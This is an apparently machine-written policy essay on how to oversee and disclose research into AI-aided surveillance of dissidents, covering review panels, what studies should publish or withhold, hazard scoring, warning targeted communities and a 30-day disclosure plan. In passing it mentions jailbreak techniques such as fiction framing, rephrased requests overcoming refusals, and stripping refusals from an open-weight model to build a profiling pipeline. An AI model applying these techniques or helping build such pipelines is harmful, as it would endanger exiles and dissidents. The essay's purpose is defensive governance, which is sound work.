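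These cases show how slowly journals act when nobody checks at the start how researchers obtained samples, but not whether journals can judge the danger of a new method. Even after a retraction, the police keep the samples and what they learned from them. An AI researcher who receives messages or face images from a security service should therefore have to give an outside reviewer evidence of how the service obtained them, not just the service's approval.

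### Comparing five overseers

Each possible overseer has at least one weakness that matters for this research. The judgements below apply to a study of how AI could help a government or company watch people.

| Overseer | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government board | Strong on secret threats, uneven on AI | Poor if its own agencies could use the finding | Slow; about 90 days under the 2026 biology policy | Strong, through law, grants and secrecy |
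| Funder | Good if it recruits a mixed panel | Depends on whether the money comes from a government or AI company | Fast; one or two weeks of discussion at Stanford | Strong before it pays, weak afterwards |
| AI company | Best on its own models and their misuse | Poor on its own customers, products and leaders | Very fast; it can close an account at once | Strong over its own models, none over downloaded ones |
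| Journal or conference | Good on methods, uneven on likely harm | Usually good, though publishers may avoid costly disputes | Late, and slow to correct mistakes | Can refuse a paper but not keep it off the internet |
| Independent body including targeted communities | Best on how people suffer harm; must hire technical staff | Potentially the best, depending on who pays and appoints it | Unproven | Little unless others agree to follow its decisions |

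The best pairing is a funder with an independent panel, because the funder can stop a study before it starts and the panel has less reason to protect a government or company. This pairing doesn't work if the funder can ignore the panel's advice in private, as Stanford's grant programme is formally free to do. The funder could agree to publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed, whenever it overrules the panel. Several funders could share one panel, so that no single government or company controlled its budget.

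The same panel could share control over helpful-only models with the companies that own them. The panel would decide which researchers had a good reason for access, and the company would check that they could use the model securely. A company that refused access would have to explain why to the panel, which could report publicly on how often companies refused. That would make it harder for a company to exclude a researcher merely because the last study embarrassed it. The panel would also need the authority to inspect companies' internal studies, since these need no outside funding.

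Journals and conferences could reinforce this by asking for evidence of early approval and checking who gave it. The Chinese genetics cases suggest that editors should ask whether any approving committee could have refused the police without suffering for it.

A government board and an AI company are a poor choice to approve and run these studies together, even though they have more combined expertise and power than any other pair. A company that wants a government contract and an agency that wants better surveillance may both prefer to keep the same finding secret. Either can still advise the panel.

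People from targeted communities bring knowledge that other reviewers lack, but taking part could endanger them. A state that spies on exiles will try to learn what the panel knows, and may threaten a member's relatives to find out. The panel could reduce this risk by letting these reviewers take part anonymously and showing them the study's design and likely effects but not the working code. The panel should also consult more than one organisation, because members of a diaspora can face different dangers and trust different leaders.

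Most studies would not need the panel's review. For a simple test of a public chatbot, weeks of review would mainly delay a useful warning. The panel could concentrate on studies that identify real people without their consent, leave behind a working tool or require a helpful-only model.

Someone who works without a grant, uses a downloaded model and posts the results on a personal website could avoid the funder, the company, the journal and the panel. A legislature could close that gap by requiring a licence for such research, but the government would then decide who may investigate its own surveillance.

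## What should be published, what held back, and who told first?

Some of what a study of AI-aided surveillance produces is much more useful for warning people than for helping an abuser. In most cases researchers should publish the conclusion and the error rates, keep back the working tool and delete the personal data. They should first tell people who can protect the targets, and no single recipient should get everything. With software flaws, researchers usually tell the manufacturer or a government agency and wait for a fix, but that works badly when the agency may want the tool and nobody can recall the model.

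### What existing studies released

| Study | Made public | Held back or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Vincent | Results, sample prompts and excerpts from the answers | Other sensitive answers; full set of responses on request |
| Pandey and colleagues | Results, sample answers, and links to the 585 prompts and the code | No access limits stated beside the links |
| Hall's Dictatorship Eval | Results and the original scenarios | Later scenarios, so that developers can't train on them |
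| Lermen and colleagues' deanonymisation study | Results, error rates and an outline of the method | Agent, exact prompts, code and data |
| Anthropic's September 2026 report | Case studies, with the company's confidence in who was responsible | Users' full conversations; some intelligence went only to authorities and other companies |

Hall kept test scenarios secret so that his test would stay valid, and they can safely be published once they are no longer in use. Lermen and colleagues withheld their deanonymisation agent to avoid equipping an abuser, and that danger lasts for as long as the agent works.

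In an appendix, Hussain and Vincent explain that they wrote their prompts to measure weaknesses, not to give operational guidance. They offer the complete responses on request but set no conditions for who may have them, which protects little unless somebody checks who is asking. Deleting the responses would be worse, because nobody can repeat the test on the same system, so outsiders would have no other way to check the labels. It would be better to supervise access to the responses and log who read what.

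Their choice of excerpts is harder to defend. They printed some of the most operationally specific answers they obtained, including one about bugging a flat that lists hiding places for microphones. Such excerpts carry the most risk and are poor evidence of what ChatGPT usually provides. The paper could instead have summarised a random sample of answers graded by an outside expert, which would have represented typical answers better and been less useful to anyone planning to bug a flat.

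The warning at the top of Pandey and colleagues' paper is about offensive content, not misuse. Publishing their prompts probably did little harm. One printed example asks for fake online personas to infiltrate political groups, which a security service could think of without a benchmark. Because the prompts are public, other researchers can repeat the test on newer models, but developers can also train on it.

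A jailbreak prompt is riskier to print than a plain request because it may still work when it is published. Hussain and Vincent printed one plain prompt and one jailbreak for each of their seven categories, and listed about 40 jailbreak techniques. Most of these, such as presenting a request as fiction, come from earlier research. Hussain and Vincent would welcome an update that stopped their prompts from working. Researchers who want this should send the exact wording to the company that makes the model a few weeks before they print it.

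OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. This gave the company time to look for misuse between releases. A developer can do this only while it still controls the weights. Researchers who study someone else's open-weight model can instead stage their findings, giving the warning first and the details later.

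### Scoring the danger

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for making such decisions at the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND.

1. The lead scientist considers whether the project could produce an *information hazard of concern*, meaning true information that someone could use to cause serious and broad harm with little or no modification.
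2. Reviewers rate the probability of harm and its impact on five-point scales adapted from the standards of US intelligence agencies.
3. The two ratings give a position in a five-by-five grid, which puts the research in one of four categories: no risk, some risk, major risk or critical risk.
4. Each category has its own recommendations. Low-risk work goes ahead without restrictions. Riskier work may continue, but the researchers may have to leave methods or data out of the publication. In rare cases the organisation stops the project.
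5. An independent body oversees the judgements made by the scientist and the organisation's leaders. The assessment takes place before, during and after the project, because the danger may change.

Repeated assessment would be as useful for surveillance research as annual checks are for biology, and the middle categories give reviewers options between full publication and a ban. But a committee that used the grid unchanged would make several mistakes.

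A rating of how probable a harm is might count harm that would happen anyway. Suppose reviewers give a 5 for the probability that a large security service will profile exiles with AI. If the service already does this, publication adds nothing to that probability. For a weaker service, the rating might be 2 if the method stays secret and 4 if it is published. Reviewers should use the difference between those two ratings, estimated separately for each kind of reader.

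The grid also omits the harm caused by not publishing. Atanda and colleagues want researchers to weigh the benefits of open science, but the danger to a dissident who isn't warned is more specific. Reviewers could rate that danger on the same two scales by asking how likely it is that someone will use the method on people who haven't been warned, and how badly those people could suffer. If a service is already using the method, withholding the research may score worse than publishing it.

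The definition of a serious hazard would also need to change. It covers broad threats to public health, agriculture, the environment and national security, so it might not cover the abduction of one exile. A government could also claim that a paper on hiding from its police threatened national security. A definition for this field should include serious harm to individuals and specify whose security it protects.

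Finally, the framework covers only information, and Atanda and colleagues warn that laboratories with physical products would need to add to it. A team with a working surveillance program would also need to add to it, because deciding what to publish does not determine who can copy the program. Reviewers should therefore rate the conclusion, the code and the data separately. With a single rating, they would either suppress a useful warning or release a tool along with it.

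Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short. A researcher who wants a striking publication may rate the danger too low, and an institution that fears bad publicity may rate it too high. The funders' panel proposed earlier for approving studies could also check these ratings.

### Clearinghouses and outside reviewers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers and companies would report a capability to one coordinating office, which would pass the report to those able to prepare defences. This makes sense for a model that helps people design pathogens or attack power stations. A research team can't know every agency and company that needs the warning, and a government has strong reasons to prevent such attacks.

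It would be dangerous to send a new method of profiling dissidents to a government office, because even honest staff might have to share the report with an intelligence agency, and the researchers might never find out. A less severe version of this problem arises when an AI company reports misuse. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". In the Malian case, the state intelligence service was the customer, so telling the Malian authorities would have alerted the operator.

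A clearinghouse could still work for surveillance research if no government ran it. Researchers could list the agencies and companies that must not receive their report, and the clearinghouse could record everyone who received it. It should store descriptions of methods and leave the code with the researchers, because security services would try to break in and a court in the host country might order it to hand over its files. Offices in two or three countries would make it harder for one government to control, but also harder to fund and secure.

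When part of a report is withheld, readers also can't tell whether it would change the conclusion. Suppose an AI company reports that governments rarely misuse its models, but leaves some examples out of the published version. An outside reviewer who saw those examples might agree that misuse is rare but still conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

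The redactions therefore mattered even though METR agreed with the overall conclusion. Someone who read only the public version could have trusted the monitoring too much. For a surveillance study, an outside reviewer could read everything and, without revealing the method, publish a short statement on whether the withheld material supports the findings and whether each cut removes something dangerous or only something embarrassing.

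The credibility of a review depends on who chooses the reviewer. A company that dislikes one review can invite somebody else next time. The independent panel should choose the reviewer, who should be free to report it if the researchers or the company refuse to show something important.

### Warning the targets and keeping the evidence

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) responded to Anthropic's report with proposals for AI companies. They want companies to treat transnational repression as a threat separate from domestic surveillance and online influence campaigns. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), which summarises their article, they base the proposals on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Those principles call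 on companies to address human rights harms in which they are involved.

Pundyk and colleagues propose standard reporting because nobody can compare AI companies without a common format. Anthropic described its cases in unusual detail, but they think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations. A useful format would record when the activity began, when the company noticed it, what the model refused, what the company did, and whether anyone warned the targets. Without both dates, a company could present a late discovery as a success.

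Standard reports would also let researchers compare cases. If several companies recorded how often a rephrased request overcame a refusal, researchers could see whether the problem was improving. But the number of cases would still be a poor measure of safety, because a company that searched harder would find more.

The second proposal is to notify communities. Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. An AI company often can't do the same, because the person described in a dossier may never have had an account with it. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning the whole affected community, in languages and formats its members can use.

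A useful warning would describe what the operators were looking for, which accounts or groups they had copied, and what people could change. A vague message that "AI is watching you" would spread fear without telling anyone what to do. The company should send the warning through several organisations that the community already trusts. Attackers could imitate it to trick people into opening a malicious link, so those organisations should be able to confirm it by another route.

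Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including evidence of who was responsible. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the same summary, reports that civil lawsuits and criminal investigations have already followed cases where digital repression led to physical harm. Which records a company may keep depends on local law and remains disputed.

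The records are themselves dangerous because they may contain the dossiers. A company that kept every conversation from the Chinese religious-affairs operation, for example, would hold a file on clergy and private citizens. It could separate the evidence about the operators from the personal details of their targets, encrypt both, and keep the targets' details only where investigators are likely to need them. It should also set a deletion date and tell the independent panel if a government demands the files.

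The proposals on detection would help researchers decide what to send to companies. Pundyk and colleagues advise companies to look for combinations of tasks, such as monitoring social media, locating people, finding their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics, rather than rely on obvious words such as "dissident". Researchers could describe such a pattern to every large provider without handing over a working system. Sharing the pattern would not help against a model running on private machines. Journalists investigating a powerful organisation may also do some of these tasks, so a person should review the flagged accounts before the company closes any.

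*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals by 8 November. Four weeks is a short time for a company to adopt a new policy, so the silence is weak evidence that these companies will reject the proposals.

### A worked case

Suppose a university team wants to know how much skill it takes to profile dissidents. One member, a competent software engineer with no experience of surveillance, downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. In three weeks, the engineer builds a system that collects public posts, links each person's accounts, infers their politics and weaknesses, and writes a dossier on them.

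The team tests the system on 60 volunteers. The system identifies 41 correctly, gives the wrong name for six and gives none for the other 13. While looking for similar software, the team finds a contractor that appears to be selling such a system to an interior ministry. The case is invented, but the consultant in Mali built a comparable platform alone.

The team could make a separate decision about each part of the study.

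| Part of the study | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | Publish | People at risk and websites need to know that one engineer can do this |
| Rates | Publish the totals, including errors; hold back the effect of each component | An accused person can cite the errors, but a breakdown shows a service which parts to copy |
| Prompts | Publish a few plain requests; hold back the instructions that connect the steps | The requests are obvious, but the connected instructions are close to a working program |
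| Code | Hold back; let an independent team run it under supervision | Others can check the result without receiving the tool |
| Modified weights | Delete after the check | Readers learn nothing from another copy, and one trained for profiling could help an abuser |
| Outputs | Publish one dossier on an invented person; show reviewers a random sample | Readers can judge the quality without seeing anyone's private life |
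| Personal data | Share with nobody outside the study; delete after the check | The volunteers agreed to a test, not to a permanent file |
| Names of users | Name the contractor and the ministry once the evidence is strong; omit junior staff | Exposure can lead to sanctions or lawsuits, but a mistaken name could endanger someone |

The team should report the error rate prominently in the paper. Six of the 47 names the system gave were wrong, or about one in eight. A lawyer could use that figure to challenge a file based on a similar system. Next to the figure, the team should state that it would be less reliable for real dissidents, who may hide more carefully than the volunteers did.

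Withholding the code makes the study harder to check, but an independent team could visit the laboratory and run the system on the researchers' own machine with new volunteers. The team would publish the success and error rates it found, and would not take a copy of the code. This would test the result better than reading the code, which would not show whether the original volunteers were easy cases. The panel could reconsider withholding the code after a year. If similar programs had become common by then, defenders might gain more from the code than abusers would.

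If the team only removed the model's refusals, deleting the modified weights protects almost nobody, because similar copies are already online. Deletion becomes important if the team also trained the model on examples of good dossiers, since that training may have given it a skill that other copies lack.

Naming the contractor carries a different risk, because fairness requires the team to ask for a response, and asking would give the contractor time to delete its website and move its data. The team should save dated copies of the evidence and place them with a lawyer or an archive abroad before asking for comment. It can publish the headline finding on time even if the evidence about the contractor is not ready.

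### Who learns what, and when

Researchers should delay publication only as long as it takes to warn people and to let websites reduce what they reveal. The 90 days or so that researchers often give a software company to fix a flaw would make little sense here, because no update can reach every downloaded copy of the model. The developer can improve its next version, and sites that host the weights can remove some copies, but anyone who has the current version can keep using it.

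A 30-day plan could work like this:

- **Day 0.** The team encrypts its files and sends the panel a written summary without the code. It leaves a sealed copy of the paper with institutions in two other countries, which have instructions to release it on day 30.
- **Day 1.** If the team has found evidence that someone is targeting particular people, it warns them through a person or organisation they trust. They learn what the danger is and how to reduce it.
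- **Day 2.** Websites outside the reach of the suspected ministry learn which public information made linking accounts easy. Companies that run AI models learn what pattern of requests to look for. The model's developer learns which kinds of help its safeguards failed to prevent.
- **Day 10.** Several community organisations issue a general warning in the relevant languages, with practical advice and a contact for questions.
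- **Day 30.** The team publishes the paper. Journalists, legislators, courts and government agencies receive it at the same time as everyone else.

The general warning reveals the headline finding before the paper does because people need the warning soonest. The remaining 20 days give the independent team time to check the figures and the websites time to finish their changes. A website that needed more time could ask the panel for one 14-day extension if it named the change it was making. An extension would delay only the outline of the method.

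Websites are told before the wider community because publicity could prompt a rush to copy public profiles. That risk should not delay telling people who are already being targeted, so they are told on the first day.

Sometimes a government has to know sooner. If the team learned that agents were planning to abduct an exile, the police in the exile's new country might be the only people able to prevent it. The team could give the police the exile's name, with the exile's consent where possible, and the evidence of the plot, but the police would not need the profiling system.

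### If the first recipient is the abuser

Now suppose the team follows the procedure for an ordinary software flaw and sends everything to its national cybersecurity agency on day 0. The agency belongs to the same government as the interior ministry that is buying such systems. It asks for the code to confirm the finding and requests 90 days of silence while it prepares a response.

With the code, the ministry's engineers might need only a week to connect the system to police and telephone records. They could then use it for 83 days before the public heard anything. Without the code, they might still build their own version from a written description in three weeks, as the team's engineer did, which would leave 69 days. Each extension would give them more time to use the system, and the agency could justify one by citing an investigation that nobody else can see.

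Under the 30-day plan, the ministry would gain much less from a leak. If it obtained the written summary on day 0 and needed three weeks to build the system, the general warning would reach dissidents 11 days before the system was ready. A warning should go out before a capable reader could turn the finding into a tool, so the build time in the study gives a rough deadline. A ministry with several good engineers might be faster, however, and a warning can't erase posts the ministry has already stored.

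The agency might not be the only unsafe recipient. The model's developer could have a contract with the ministry, a website could be subject to its orders, and a community organisation could include an informer. The plan limits what any of them could pass on. The developer would know which safeguards failed but not how the system links accounts. An informer would know that a warning was coming, without learning how to build such a system. The informer could still tip off the contractor, so the team needs to save its evidence before it contacts the community.

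If the researchers live in the ministry's country, it could still search their laboratory, classify the work or threaten them with prosecution. The sealed copies abroad would make the work harder to suppress, but they might also make the government angrier. The researchers should move the code and data out of the country before the tests begin, or have a foreign partner build the system and publish under the partner's name. If they have no partner and can't tell which recipients are safe, they should skip the private notices and give everyone the main finding and the protective advice on the same day.
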